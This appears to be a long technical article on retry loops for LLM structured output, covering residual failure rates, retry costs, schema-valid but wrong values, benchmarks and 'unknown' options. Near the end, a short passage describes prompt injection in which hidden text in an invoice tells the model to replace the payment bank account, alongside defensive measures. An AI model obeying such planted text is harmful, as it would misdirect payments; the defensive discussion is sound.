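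*R*(*K*) = β/(α + β) × (β + 1)/(α + β + 1) × … × (β + *K*)/(α + β + *K*)

Each factor is the chance that a request that has failed so far will fail again. The factors rise towards 1 because easy requests pass early, so the remaining requests are harder. For large *K*, the product falls as a power law, in proportion to *K*^(−α).

When α and β are both 1, every success chance is equally common and *R*(*K*) is 1/(*K* + 2). Half of first attempts fail, and a fifth of requests still fail after three retries. Reducing the failure rate to 5% takes 18 retries, while the usual formula gives 4. Each further halving of the failure rate takes about twice as many total attempts.

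For Shen's data, the failure counts after the first attempt and the first retry give an α of about 4.0 and a β of about 0.5. The table compares the four models with the real counts.

| | First attempt | After 1 retry | After 2 retries | After 3 retries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures counted by Shen | 106 | 29 | 10 | 10 |
| Same failure rate on every attempt | 106 | 11.7 | 1.3 | 0.14 |
| Constant 73% repair rate | 106 | 29 | 7.9 | 2.2 |
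| Ten unrepairable cases, the rest alike | 106 | 29 | 13.8 | 10.7 |
| Beta-distributed success chances | 106 | 29 | 11.2 | 5.2 |

The Beta model comes closest to the observed count after two retries, and the model with unrepairable cases comes closest after three. The second model fits well there partly because I based its figure of ten unrepairable cases on the final count. Four counts are too few to settle which model is right, but in both models a third retry fixes far fewer failures than the usual formula predicts.

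### What repeated sampling shows

Studies that sampled the same code and mathematics problems many times suggest that requests differ greatly in difficulty. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran 16 models five times on each of 99 programming problems. On average, 79.7% of the problems either passed all five runs or failed all five. If every problem had the same pass rate, between 20% and 80%, at most a third would be expected to do so.

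Bay and Yearick examined whether a problem's difficulty changes between sessions, using data in which a small Llama model attempted 500 mathematics problems 256 times in each of five sessions. Each problem's success rate barely changed between sessions. Repeated attempts at one problem therefore behave much like independent draws, and the usual formula is wrong mainly because it applies one average rate to problems of different difficulty.

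Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, found the same pattern with the Pythia family of models on 128 mathematics problems. With more attempts, the chance of still having no correct answer fell exponentially for each problem, but the average over all problems fell as a power law. They proved that the average follows a power law if the density of success chances near zero does too and, under mild conditions, only if it does. A few nearly impossible problems therefore determine how slowly the average improves.

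A fitted curve is least reliable where success chances are very small, because a few attempts per problem reveal little about them. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that one common way of fitting a Beta distribution puts too much weight on the hardest problems, which would make the estimated residual failure rate too high.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, tested much larger numbers of attempts. Eight reasoning models added and multiplied numbers of one to ten digits in base 10 and base 7. Each of the 320 combinations of model, base, operation and length had 50 problems, with 32 attempts per problem. In 85 combinations, at least one problem remained unsolved after all 32 attempts.

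The success rate on the first attempt was a poor predictor of the success rate after retries. DeepSeek-R1-Distill 1.5B solved 8% of three-digit base-7 additions on its first attempt and 98% within 32 attempts. It solved no base-7 multiplications of seven or more digits, even within 32 attempts.

Liu and colleagues caution that an unsolved problem may still be solvable. A problem with a 9% chance of success per attempt would go unsolved in 32 attempts about 5% of the time. In one combination, going from 16 attempts to 32 solved another 32% of the problems. With a limit of three retries, it hardly matters whether a request is impossible or just unlikely to succeed, since one with a 1% chance of success per attempt will still fail 96% of the time.

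### When feedback beats the formula

The studies of repeated sampling sent the same prompt each time. An error-feedback retry changes the prompt, so it can fail much less often than the first attempt.

The clearest case is Claude Haiku 4.5, whose first attempts all failed in Verma's study. The usual formula therefore predicts that every call would fail no matter how many retries were allowed, but only 24 of 475 calls still failed after the retries. The other eight models failed on 229 of 2,421 first attempts. For them, the formula predicts that 0.2 calls would still fail after the retries, and one did.

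In *Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement*, LaVoie, Andujar Lugo and colleagues (2026) had no failures left after retries. Four models translated 151 descriptions of systems into SysMLv2, a formal language for engineering designs. A commercial checker tested each file, and any errors it found were sent back to the model until the file passed. Of the 604 first attempts, 295 failed. The number of failures fell to 94, 34, 11 and 2 over the first four retries, and the last two cases passed within seven. The usual formula predicts 144 failures after one retry and 17 after four.

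Each retry removed about two thirds of the remaining failures, with no sign of the plateau in Shen's data. One likely reason is that a valid design file always existed. The checker tested only whether engineering software would accept the file, not whether the file matched the description, so there was no equivalent of the missing dosage unit.

The failure rate can be above zero even when a test shows no failures. If the true rate is *q*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* requests is (1 − *q*)^*n*. Setting this chance to 5% gives an upper limit on *q* of about 3/*n*, which is 0.5% for the 604 cases. A developer who tests 100 invoices and sees no failures can only rule out rates above about 3%.

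### What the retries cost

A request makes a retry only if it is still failing, so the average number of calls per request is one plus the residual rates before each retry:

calls = 1 + *R*(0) + *R*(1) + … + *R*(*K* − 1)

In Shen's study, the average number of attempts per call was 1 + (106 + 29 + 10)/960, or 1.15. It was 1.11 for Qwen, 1.14 for Gemma and 1.20 for Llama. In Verma's study, GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 1.04 attempts per call and Haiku averaged 2.80.

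Retries can increase token use faster than the number of calls, because an error-feedback prompt is longer than the original. Verma's loop kept every rejected reply and error in the conversation, while Shen's kept only the latest. If a request has 2,000 tokens, a record 1,000 and an error message 100, the prompts for four attempts total 14,600 tokens with the full history and 11,300 with only the latest failure, compared with 2,000 for a request that succeeds on the first attempt.

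tianpan.co's *The Structured-Output Retry Loop Is Your Hidden Compute Waste*, a blog post, therefore recommends limiting tokens instead of attempts, for example to twice what a successful request uses. In the invoice example, a successful request uses 3,000 tokens in total. A limit of 6,000 would allow one retry, which brings the total to 7,100, and then stop the loop.

Retry limits multiply across layers. If the network client, the validation loop and a job scheduler that repeats failed jobs each allow three retries, one invoice can cause up to 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 requests. In that case, the model would write 16 complete records for an invoice that may have no date to extract. To prevent this, the validation loop should report exhausted retries as a final failure that the scheduler must not repeat.

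### Failures across a chain of calls

With 10 of 960 calls still failing after the last retry, the failure rate is 1.04% per call. A program that makes 20 such calls in a row finishes only if all of them succeed. If failures are independent, the chance of that is 0.9896²⁰, or 81%, so about 19% of runs fail. To keep the failure rate of the whole run to 1%, each call could fail only about 0.05% of the time.

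The calculation assumes that every step has the same residual failure rate, which is often false. Of Haiku's 24 calls that ran out of retries in Verma's study, 23 occurred in the second of the three steps, where the model had to collect facts. Changing that step's schema or prompt could prevent more failures than raising the retry limit for all three.

Liu and colleagues add a second source of failure, the accepted record that is wrong. Let ρ be the chance that the checker rejects an attempt, *R* the number of attempts allowed per step, and α the share of accepted outputs that are wrong. (Here α has nothing to do with the Beta distribution.) If retries at each step are independent and an error can't be corrected later, a run of *N* steps is entirely correct with probability

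[(1 − ρ^*R*)(1 − α)]^*N*

More retries raise the chance that each step produces a record that passes validation, but they don't change the share of accepted records that are wrong. If that share is 1% and errors are independent across steps, a 20-step run is fully correct at most 82% of the time, however many retries each step allows.

### Choosing the limit

The most useful number for choosing a limit is the share of remaining failures that each retry repairs. These are the rates for the two studies that counted failures after every retry:

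| Retry | Shen: repaired | LaVoie and colleagues: repaired |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77 of 106 (73%) | 201 of 295 (68%) |
| 2 | 19 of 29 (66%) | 60 of 94 (64%) |
| 3 | 0 of 10 | 23 of 34 (68%) |
| 4 | Not run | 9 of 11 (82%) |

Shen's loop would have done as well with a retry limit of two as with three. In LaVoie and colleagues' 604 cases, a limit of two would have left 34 (5.6%) unfinished, and a limit of four would have left 2.

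Results from code repair vary similarly. *Is Three the Magic Number?* (Kiecker, Reichmann and colleagues, 2026) tested six code-related workflows with three models, allowing up to ten retries. Most of the gain came from the first three or four retries, and those after the fifth to seventh added almost nothing. One workflow gained less than 1% from each retry after the first, while another still completed 12.7% more tasks on the fourth. Developers usually choose these limits without evidence, according to the paper. In *IaC-Guard-V* (2026), which repaired faulty server configurations, a third retry added only 2 percentage points on average.

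Another retry is worthwhile when *hV* is greater than *c*, where *c* is the cost of a call, *V* is the cost of an unresolved record, and *h* is the share of the remaining failures that the retry repairs. If a call costs €0.01 and having a person enter the invoice by hand costs €1, the retry must repair more than 1% of the remaining failures. For a very long document, where a call costs €0.40, it must repair more than 40%.

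For short records, then, the price of a call rarely justifies a low retry limit. Delay may justify one if someone is waiting for the answer, since retries run one after another. Under the rule, every valid record also counts as a success, even one with an invented date.

Estimating *h* for later retries takes a lot of data. Only 10 of Shen's 960 cases reached the third retry. Zero repairs in 10 cases is compatible with a true repair rate of up to about 26%, which would easily justify another €0.01 call. At that rate, collecting 30 such cases would take nearly 2,900 requests.

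A developer can start with a retry limit of two or three and run a test set with a higher limit, perhaps six. The log should record each attempt's outcome, the failing field and the kind of error. If retries stop fixing outputs well before the limit, the developer can examine the remaining failures, which may need a new schema or a better error message. In Ray and Goyal's games, extra calls were useless with a bare error, but Llama kept improving through six calls when the feedback was more detailed.

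### What to return at the limit

When the retries run out, the calling program needs a result that it can't mistake for a valid record. tianpan.co suggests a typed failure with a reason code, or the best partial record with a flag. For the invoice, a typed failure could look like this:

```json
{
  "status": "retries_exhausted",
  "retryable": false,
  "attempts": 3,
  "field": "date",
  "error": "Input should be a valid string",
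  "document_id": "invoice-4417"
}
```

Truncation, refusal and a rejected schema should have separate status values, since each needs a different response. The `retryable` field stops the scheduler from restarting the job, and the document number lets a person find the original invoice.

A partial record may be good enough for a search index, where a missing date does little harm, but a payment program should fail closed and pay nothing. The rejected records can go into a log for whoever handles the invoice, but they should stay out of the fields the payment program reads.

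## Wrong values that pass validation

A request that runs out of retries produces an error, but a record that passes validation goes straight to the payment program even if its values are wrong. A semantic error is a wrong, invented or missing value in a schema-valid output. If no later check catches it, it becomes a silent error and the program acts on it.

### Five kinds of error on one invoice

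The Marsh & Sons invoice is dated 14 March 2026 and lists copier paper at €480.00, delivery at €35.00 and a total of €515.00. Each record in the table has one error, and the invoice schema accepts all of them. The last column shows whether the rule that compares the total with the line items would catch the error.

| Kind of error | What the record contains | Caught by the sum rule? |
|---|---|---|
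| Wrong value | The date 2026-03-19 | No |
| Invented value | A third line item, "Handling", at 0.00 | No |
| Omitted value | No line item for delivery | Yes |
| Values that contradict one another | A total of 551.00 above items of 480.00 and 35.00 | Yes |
| Right value in the wrong place | Copier paper at 35.00, delivery at 480.00 | No |

The kinds overlap, since a total of 551.00 is also a wrong value. The sum rule catches the omission only because the model copied the printed total. If the model had instead added up the items it found and written 480.00, the record would have been consistent and passed.

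Ferguson and colleagues compare the output with the correct record to separate omission, where the output lacks a value that the record has, from hallucination, where the output has a value but the record has null. Hallucination is usually worse for a payment program, because an empty field is easier to notice than a plausible but false date.

The kind of document affects which errors are common. LlamaIndex's *ExtractBench* (2026), which is unrelated to Ferguson and colleagues' benchmark of the same name, scored systems on how many values they returned correctly, with penalties for missing and extra ones. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 87.9% on documents of up to ten pages and 27.9% on those over 50 pages. On long documents, systems lost points mainly by dropping whole records, and a list of 40 creditors passes validation just as the full list of 400 does. On crowded forms, the typical error was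 filling in a value for a blank box. Such forms also repeat dates, amounts and identifiers in the same format, so a real value can easily end up in the wrong field.

A single wrong value can do damage. In a test from *The Constraint Tax* (Ray, 2026), a model asked for a 30-minute meeting returned a valid calendar entry with the right date, time, attendee and topic, but a duration of 180 minutes.

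### Why the validator accepts them

A validator checks only whether a record fits the schema and doesn't compare it with the source document. If a bug paired today's invoice with yesterday's record, the record would still pass.

The set of permitted values is also very large. The invoice schema allows three currencies, and its date pattern accepts any eight digits, which makes 100 million possible dates. There are 100,000 possible totals under €1,000. Together, these three fields have 30 trillion valid combinations, only one of which is correct for a given invoice. Restricting the dates to real days in 2026 reduces the number to about 110 million.

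Tighter rules catch some semantic errors. If the correct total is 515.00, a maximum of 10,000 would reject 51,500, the result of losing the decimal point. But no reasonable limit would accept 515.00 and reject 551.00, the result of swapping two digits.

### The Structured Output Benchmark

Singh, Khurdula and colleagues (2026), in *The Structured Output Benchmark*, measured the gap between validity and correctness. They gave 21 models a source text, a question and a schema, and compared each answer with a reference answer. The sources were 5,000 sets of Wikipedia passages, 209 PDF pages and 115 meetings, all given to the models as text, so the results don't depend on how well a model handles images or sound.

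In one task, the model receives passages about the film directors Hal Ashby and Ciro Ippolito and must say whether they had the same nationality. The schema requires a list of directors with their nationalities, a true-or-false answer and a text field for the reasoning.

The main measure, value accuracy, is the share of expected values that the output matches exactly, in the expected position:

| Source | Best value accuracy | Model | Best share of fully correct records |
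|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia passages | 83.0% | GLM-4.7 | 52.6% |
| PDF pages | 67.2% | Gemma 4 31B | 13.0% |
| Meeting transcripts | 23.7% | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Under 1% |

On the Wikipedia passages, the median model produced schema-valid output 97.5% of the time. GPT-5.4 did so 99.97% of the time, but only 82.5% of its values were correct, and fewer than half of its records were entirely correct.

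The meeting transcripts were much longer than the other sources, averaging about 7,400 tokens compared with 919 for the Wikipedia passages. They also had several speakers, and the answers were scattered across the conversation.

It would be wrong to read the table as saying that 17% of values from the best model on text are false. The scoring is strict in several ways:

- **Wording counts.** "United States" scores zero where the reference has "American", and "First of December" fails against "December 1st". Other mismatches are real errors, such as a target market of "25 to 35" where the meeting had settled on 15 to 35.
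- **Order counts.** The invoice record has eight values. If a model lists delivery before copier paper, all four values in the line items are in the wrong positions, and a perfectly good record scores 50%.
- **One missing item can cost the whole record.** On the Wikipedia tasks, an output scores zero if its structure differs too much from the reference. An invoice record without the delivery line has six of eight values right, but it would fall below the threshold and score nothing.
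- **Invalid outputs score zero.** GLM-4.7 had 97.2% valid outputs on text, so its accuracy on the valid ones alone was about 85%.

The reasoning field may matter too. If the reference answer for the two directors includes a written explanation, a model would have to match it word for word. The other five values would be four for the directors and one for the true-or-false answer, so a model that phrased the explanation differently could score at most five out of six, or 83%.

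The reference answers also contain mistakes. Singh and colleagues checked five samples of 100 text records and estimated that about 3% still had an error. They corrected the errors they found. At that rate, faulty references account for only a small part of the 17%.

On a softer measure that gives partial credit for shared words, the best models score 88.7% on Wikipedia passages, 83.7% on PDF pages and 46.4% on transcripts. A good deal of the gap on Wikipedia passages and PDF pages therefore comes from the scoring, but transcript scores are low on both measures.

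### Newer models and business documents

Singh and colleagues work for JigsawStack, which included its own model in the ranking. By July 2026, the benchmark's public leaderboard, Interfaze's *Structured Output Benchmark (SOB) Leaderboard*, had grown to 29 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. The best score on text had risen since the paper to 84.5% (Gemini 3.1 Pro), while the best scores on PDF pages and transcripts had not changed.

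Results on invoices and receipts are closer to the running example. *Beyond Logprobs* (2026) reports that frontier models failed on 26% of fields in DocILE, a set of invoices with 55 fields each. On a set of receipts, *Valid Per-Field Selective Risk Control for Document Extraction* (2026) found that 49.0% of the values a frontier model returned were correct. That model read text produced by optical character recognition, so misread characters could account for some of its errors. The gap between valid and correct output is larger for complicated layouts. In Ferguson and colleagues' tests, 90% of the outputs for sports results were valid, but the pass rate for their contents was 12.5%.

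The most recent models still make mistakes on hard documents. *ExtractBench Pro* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents, which can reread a document and write code to check their work, on 100 synthetic business documents. Claude Code with Opus 5.5 returned no wrong values for 61 of them, and Codex with GPT-6 Astra returned none for 59. The documents included diagrams and terms with unusual definitions. Some had thousands of values, and one error in any of them would exclude the document from these counts.

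Those figures are a poor guide to performance on ordinary invoices, because Zhang and colleagues made the documents harder until most of the systems they tried failed. They also work for LlamaIndex, whose extraction product ranks close behind the two agents and costs less.

Fronset's *Schema Filling and Fact Extraction Need Different Models and Checks* compares models from late November 2026 on two tasks. The median score was 9.24 out of 10 for turning text into a structured record and 6.93 for extracting individual facts. Fronset sells a service that picks a model for each task, so it has an interest in the difference, and scores on different tasks aren't strictly comparable. The pattern does fit the other results, since a schema doesn't determine which facts to record.

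### Restaurant orders that should not go through

In *When JSON Is Not Enough*, Li (2026) used OrderBench, a benchmark of 300 restaurant orders and a menu of seven products, to study errors with consequences. The model turns each customer's request into a JSON order with a status (accepted, needs clarification or rejected for safety), a list of items and any allergies or dietary needs.

Li counted an order as right only if its products, quantities, sizes, changes, allergies and status were all exact. An unsafe acceptance is an order that the model accepted even though it conflicted with an allergy or diet, or included a product or addition that the restaurant doesn't sell. Four open-weight models each processed every order once in prompt-only mode and once with the provider's schema enforcement.

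| Model | Mode | Schema-valid | Right | Unsafe acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | Prompt-only | 100% | 83.0% | 0.3% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | Enforced | 100% | 81.3% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3 30B | Prompt-only | 100% | 31.3% | 15.0% |
| Qwen3 30B | Enforced | 100% | 30.7% | 14.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Prompt-only | 68.7% | 31.7% | 13.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Enforced | 100% | 36.0% | 8.3% |
| Gemma 2 2B | Prompt-only | 91.7% | 0.0% | 45.0% |
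| Gemma 2 2B | Enforced | 100% | 2.0% | 41.7% |

The unsafe percentages are shares of all 300 orders, but only 150 of them contained anything that could be unsafe. With enforcement on, Gemma accepted 125 of those 150.

Two of the failures show how ordinary the errors look. One customer asks for "Two vegan bowls, only one with avocado." In simplified form, the correct list of items and the one from Qwen3 are:

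```
Correct:  [{"item": "vegan bowl", "quantity": 1, "add": ["avocado"]},
           {"item": "vegan bowl", "quantity": 1, "add": []}]

Qwen3:    [{"item": "vegan bowl", "quantity": 2, "add": ["avocado"]}]
```

The other customer mentions a peanut allergy and asks for satay noodles. Gemma accepted the order. Both outputs came from runs with schema enforcement.

The share of right orders is also a harsh measure here. Leaving out a default size makes an order wrong, and such conventions may explain better than misunderstanding why Qwen3 got only 40% of the simplest orders right. GPT-OSS chose the correct status in about 98% of cases, so most of its errors were in the details. Strict scoring doesn't explain unsafe acceptances as easily. The benchmark is artificial, and Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B are small, old models, so the rates don't apply to a real restaurant using a current model.

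OrderBench's schema allowed models to answer "needs clarification" or "rejected for safety", but the weaker models often didn't. Many schemas don't include options like these.

### How a schema can force an error

The invoice schema requires a currency and allows EUR, GBP or USD. If an invoice shows only "515.00", the model has to choose one of the three without evidence. The date field has the same problem, because its pattern would reject "not stated".

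*PhantomFill* (Usman, 2026) tested this by asking the same question about the same input in three output formats. The input was a social media post with a count of likes and replies but not the replies themselves, and the question was how people had reacted. Without the replies, any description of the reaction was invented. The formats were plain prose, JSON in which every field could be null or "insufficient evidence", and JSON with required fields and no such option. The table gives the share of outputs with an invented reaction.

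| Model | Prose | JSON with a way out | JSON with required fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 88% | 60% | 100% |
| Eight other open-weight models | 65–100% | 92–100% | 100% |

GPT-5.5 is the clearest case, because in prose it almost always reported that there were no replies to read. Claude Haiku 4.5 invented no values for required fields. All 40 times, it refused to fill them in and explained why in prose. A validation loop would treat that honest reply as a failure and retry.

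Telling the models not to guess at people's reactions greatly reduced made-up details in prose, but with required fields it made no difference for four of the six models. That part of the test had only ten trials per model.

The type of field also matters. In a related test, GPT-5.5 filled in a support ticket for a phone call that nobody had transcribed. It invented the customer's mood, which it had to choose from a closed list, in all 20 trials. It never invented a quotation from the customer, because that field took free text and the model could write that no quote was available. The currency on the invoice is therefore a riskier field than the vendor's name.

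In *SO-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for extracting data from images, the prompt instructs the model to use the first value on a closed list when it can't find a required value and the list has no stated default. If a currency list began with euros, every invoice without a currency would be recorded in euros, and nothing in the record would distinguish it from an invoice that was actually in euros.

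A minimum list length can also lead models to return too many items. Barali and Paudel (2026), in *Padding to k*, asked eight open-weight models to list items from 558 real documents. The main comparison covered cases where the document held fewer items than the schema's minimum of three or five. Without the minimum, 34.5% of lists were too long. Including it in the prompt's schema raised this to 55.4%, and enforcing it during generation raised it to 90.1%.

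One of the documents was an email containing a single request. When asked for at least three requests, Qwen3.5-9B returned the real one, a follow-up sentence that asked for nothing, and the sign-off, "Thanks, Alan". Most of the padding was, like this, real text from the documents. If an invoice has two charges and the schema requires at least three line items, the third item is most likely to be the total or a line from the payment terms.

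Retries made the problem worse. When Barali and Paudel sent too-short lists back with the validation error, the share of lists with too many items rose from 10.0% to 69.0% with Qwen3.5-9B and from 14.0% to 78.3% with Kimi K3. The retry loop worked as designed, but it turned many truthful records that failed validation into false ones that passed.

### Giving the model an "unknown" value

The usual remedy is to let the schema express that a value is missing. For the invoice, three fields would change:

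```json
"date": {"type": ["string", "null"],
         "pattern": "^[0-9]{4}-[0-9]{2}-[0-9]{2}$"},
"currency": {"enum": ["EUR", "GBP", "USD", "not_stated"]},
"status": {"enum": ["complete", "needs_clarification"]}
```

JSON Schema applies `pattern` only to strings, so null passes that check. All three fields should stay on the `required` list. The model has to write null explicitly in that case, so the program can distinguish a date that isn't on the invoice from one the model left out. A named value such as `not_stated` carries more information than null, because a developer can add others, such as `illegible`. Someone can then ask the supplier about an invoice with no date, or get a better scan of a smudged one.

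Tests of this remedy have had mixed results. In Usman's experiment, it stopped GPT-5.5 from inventing values, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 still invented a reaction in 90% of trials, and the nine open-weight models did so in 60% to 100%. Usman then enforced the schema during generation for five of the open-weight models, with "insufficient evidence" or null available in each field. None chose either option for the mood, the themes or the sample reaction. A few did for the level of controversy, after making up everything else.

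*Depth and Autonomy* (2025) describes a more successful test, in which a model had to list items of evidence when the right response was to abstain. When it could list anywhere from 0 to 10 items, it listed 5.3 on average. With an explicit option to abstain, it listed none in all 50 runs. An explicit option to abstain may therefore work where permitting zero items doesn't.

Barali and Paudel's models fell in between. With a minimum list length enforced, offering "N/A" as an entry cut the share of padded lists from 90.1% to 51.0%, though the two smallest models barely used it. Removing the minimum is better when the document determines the list's length.

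A model that is allowed to leave something out will sometimes leave out too much. Barali and Paudel added a sentence to the prompt asking for all available items if there were fewer than the minimum. Over-long lists became slightly rarer than with no minimum, but the share of real items that the models missed rose from 17.0% to 24.3%.

*BatteryLake* (2026), which describes a system for extracting data about battery tests, treats this as a trade-off between coverage, the share of fields for which the model gives a value, and conditional error, the share of those values that are wrong. Suppose a model extracts the dates from 100 invoices under a schema that requires a date, and it gets 8 wrong. Coverage is 100% and conditional error is 8%. Now suppose the schema allows null, and the model returns it for six of the dates it would have got wrong and four it would have got right. Coverage falls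 to 90%, and conditional error falls to 2.2%, since 2 of the remaining 90 dates are wrong.

In this example, a person has to look up ten dates, which prevents six wrong ones. If a wrong date costs €20 to fix and a look-up costs €1, the developer spends €10 to save €120. The look-ups may not be worth it for a search index, where a wrong date costs almost nothing.

Downstream programs also have to handle the new value. A payment program that reads `not_stated` as a currency code will break, and one that silently replaces null with today's date will undo the change.

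Before relying on the null option, a developer can test it on invoices with the date removed and on the same invoices with the date intact. The first set shows how often the model uses null when it should, and the second how often it uses null when it shouldn't. Usman's results differed so much between models, and for some models between the two subjects, that results from another model or kind of document are a poor guide. Neither the null option nor these tests help when the model misreads a value, such as reading 515.00 as 551.00, because it still has a value to report.

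### Values planted in the source

Attackers plant some wrong values. For example, the sender of an invoice can include text that tells the model to change a field such as the bank account for payment, perhaps in white on white so that a person won't notice it. This is a form of prompt injection, an attack in which a model treats text in its input as instructions. A schema limits the attack to the permitted fields, but the attacker's account number has the same form as a real one, so the record passes and no retry follows. Checking that the number occurs in the document doesn't help either, because the attacker put it there. The safest defence is to avoid taking such values from the document. The payment program can look up the supplier's account in the company's own records and stop the payment if the invoice gives a different one. It also helps to give the model that reads the document no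 power to make payments or change supplier records, so that an attack can at most produce a bad record.

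## Whether making an output valid makes it correct

The case for validation retries rests on three premises:

1. A record that fails validation is useless to the next program.
2. Retries turn most failed requests into valid records.
3. Records rescued by a retry are as accurate as records that passed at once.

If all three are true, a retry loop delivers more usable records, and the average record is as good as before. Failed records are mostly useless, though code can salvage some by stripping a markdown fence. Verma's study showed that retries also produce valid records.

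There is much less evidence that the repaired records are accurate, because Verma and LaVoie et al. both counted an output as repaired once it passed the format check.

### Fewer visible failures, more silent errors

In an invented example, a program sends 1,000 invoices to a model. The validator accepts 900 of the records on the first attempt, and 95% of those are correct. Retries produce valid records for 99 of the other 100 invoices, but only 70% of those are correct.

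| | Without retries | With retries |
|---|---|---|
| Right records | 855 | 924 |
| Silent errors | 45 | 75 |
| Visible failures | 100 | 1 |

The loop produces correct records for 69 more invoices, but it also adds 30 silent errors, which raises the error rate among accepted records from 5.0% to 7.5%. If the rescued records were as accurate as the others, silent errors would rise only from 45 to 50. Someone who monitors only failed requests would see failures drop from 100 to 1 and conclude that the system was almost perfect.

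Whether retries are worthwhile depends on what each kind of failure costs. Suppose a person can enter a failed invoice by hand for €1, without mistakes, and fixing a wrong value in the payment system costs €20. Without retries, the errors and failures cost 45 × €20 + 100 × €1 = €1,000. With retries, they cost 74.7 × €20 + €1 = €1,495. In a search index, where a wrong value might cost only €0.10, retries would reduce the total from about €105 to about €8.

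The earlier rule for choosing a retry limit, *hV* > *c*, treats every valid record as a success. If *a* is the share of rescued records that are right and *S* is the cost of a silent error, another retry is worthwhile when

*h* × (*V* − (1 − *a*)*S*) > *c*

With *V* at €1 and *S* at €20, the bracket is zero when *a* is 0.95 and −€5 when *a* is 0.7. So if fewer than 95% of rescued payment records are right, even a free retry loses money.

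Rescued records might be worse because the requests that fail are often the difficult ones. A blurred scan can lead a model to both break the format and misread the total. Without retries, the format error would happen to send that invoice to a person, but a successful retry skips that review. A retry can also cause an error by pushing the model to satisfy a rule that doesn't fit the document, as when Barali and Paudel's models padded lists to reach a minimum length.

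A developer can measure the difference by logging how many attempts each record took, then checking by hand a sample of the records that passed on the first attempt and a sample of those that needed retries. With 50 records in each sample, the invented figures would give two or three errors in the first and about fifteen in the second, a gap too wide to be chance.

### Bad format as a warning sign

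Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, argue that a badly formatted answer is more likely to be wrong, and that a program should discard it instead of repairing it. Their task was the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks this takes 2²⁰ − 1 moves, just over a million. GPT-4.1 mini made one move per call, returning the move and the new position in a fixed format, and a vote among several answers decided each step.

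Meyerson and colleagues compared two parsers on the first two answers for every step. One parser repaired common formatting faults, such as a missing bracket, while the other discarded faulty outputs. They counted the steps on which both answers were wrong, because repeated errors at the same step can lead a vote to the wrong answer.

At an error rate of about 1 in 1,000, independent errors should coincide on only one or two steps in a million. Errors coincided much more often when the model could write long outputs, and the repairing parser let through more of these double errors than the discarding one.

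One sample output suggests why. The model treated three moves as legal when only one was, went over the rules several times, and hit its 2,048-token limit halfway through writing the new position. The move it had settled on was illegal. The same faulty reasoning had caused both the wrong answer and the broken format. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were also less reliable, with only about 90% correct compared with roughly 99.9% of shorter ones.

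However, the discarding parser also checked that each of the 20 disks appeared exactly once in the new position, which the repairing parser did not. That check concerns content, like the rule that an invoice's total must equal the sum of its line items, so part of the improvement may not be due to format.

Ray's tests of small models point the other way. In prompt-only mode, 61.5% of outputs were valid, and 19.7% had the right answer, whether or not the format was right. Valid but wrong outputs made up 49.5% of the total, so 12.0% were valid and right, and 7.7% were right but malformed. The right answer therefore appeared in about 20% of both the valid and the malformed outputs, so bad format was no evidence of a wrong answer in that experiment. On Boolean logic questions in particular, the models often wrote the right value inside a malformed object.

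Fenced JSON is the clearest case of a format error that is only a habit. In Verma's study, Claude Haiku 4.5 put its JSON in code fences on every first attempt, so the fences could not distinguish its good records from its bad ones.

A fault suggests that an output's values are wrong only if it is more common in wrong outputs than in right ones. Suppose 50 of 1,000 invoice records have wrong values. If the model puts code fences around 30% of both right and wrong records, 285 right records and 15 wrong ones are fenced, so 5% of the fenced records are wrong, the same as overall. If it leaves brackets unclosed in 40% of wrong records but only 2% of right ones, 19 right records and 20 wrong ones have unclosed brackets, so more than half of those records are wrong.

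It is therefore reasonable for code to strip Markdown fences and remove stray commas, since neither repair changes a value. Closing the bracket on an unclosed record is different, because the missing part may include a line item and the repair would hide the loss.

Discarding badly formatted outputs takes more calls. If a share *v* of outputs is well formatted, each usable answer takes 1/*v* calls on average. This was practical for Meyerson and colleagues because each of their calls covered a single move. It would be expensive for a record of 25,000 tokens. None of Haiku's first attempts were well formatted, so a program that discarded fenced outputs and sent the same prompt again might never finish.

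### Retrying until valid compared with masking

Constrained decoding avoids rejected outputs altogether, but it can also produce different values from a retry loop that uses the same model and the same prompt. Suppose an invoice is in Ukrainian hryvnias, whose currency code is UAH, and the schema permits only EUR, GBP and USD. Suppose the model writes the code one letter at a time, with these invented probabilities:

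| First letter | Probability | What the model writes next | Share valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| U | 0.9 | AH nine times in ten, otherwise SD | 10% |
| E | 0.1 | UR | 100% |

The schema accepts only USD and EUR, but the model writes UAH in 81% of attempts, USD in 9% and EUR in 10%. If the program resends the request until a record is valid, 47% of the valid records contain USD (0.09/0.19) and 53% contain EUR. Under constrained decoding, U and E are both permitted first letters, so the model still starts with U 90% of the time. The mask then allows only S followed by D, so 90% of the records contain USD.

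In this example every valid record is wrong, but the retry loop is easier to debug than constrained decoding. With a limit of three retries, 0.81⁴, or 43%, of requests fail all four attempts, and the log shows the rejected value, UAH, so a developer can see which currency the schema lacks. Under constrained decoding, every invoice passes validation and most hryvnia amounts are labeled as dollars.

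Masking does better than retrying when the model's preferred answer is correct but hard to fit into the schema. Suppose the model usually describes an item correctly but exceeds the length limit, and occasionally writes "Goods", which always fits. Retrying makes "Goods" more common among the accepted outputs. A mask that enforces the limit keeps the correct description, though it may cut it short.

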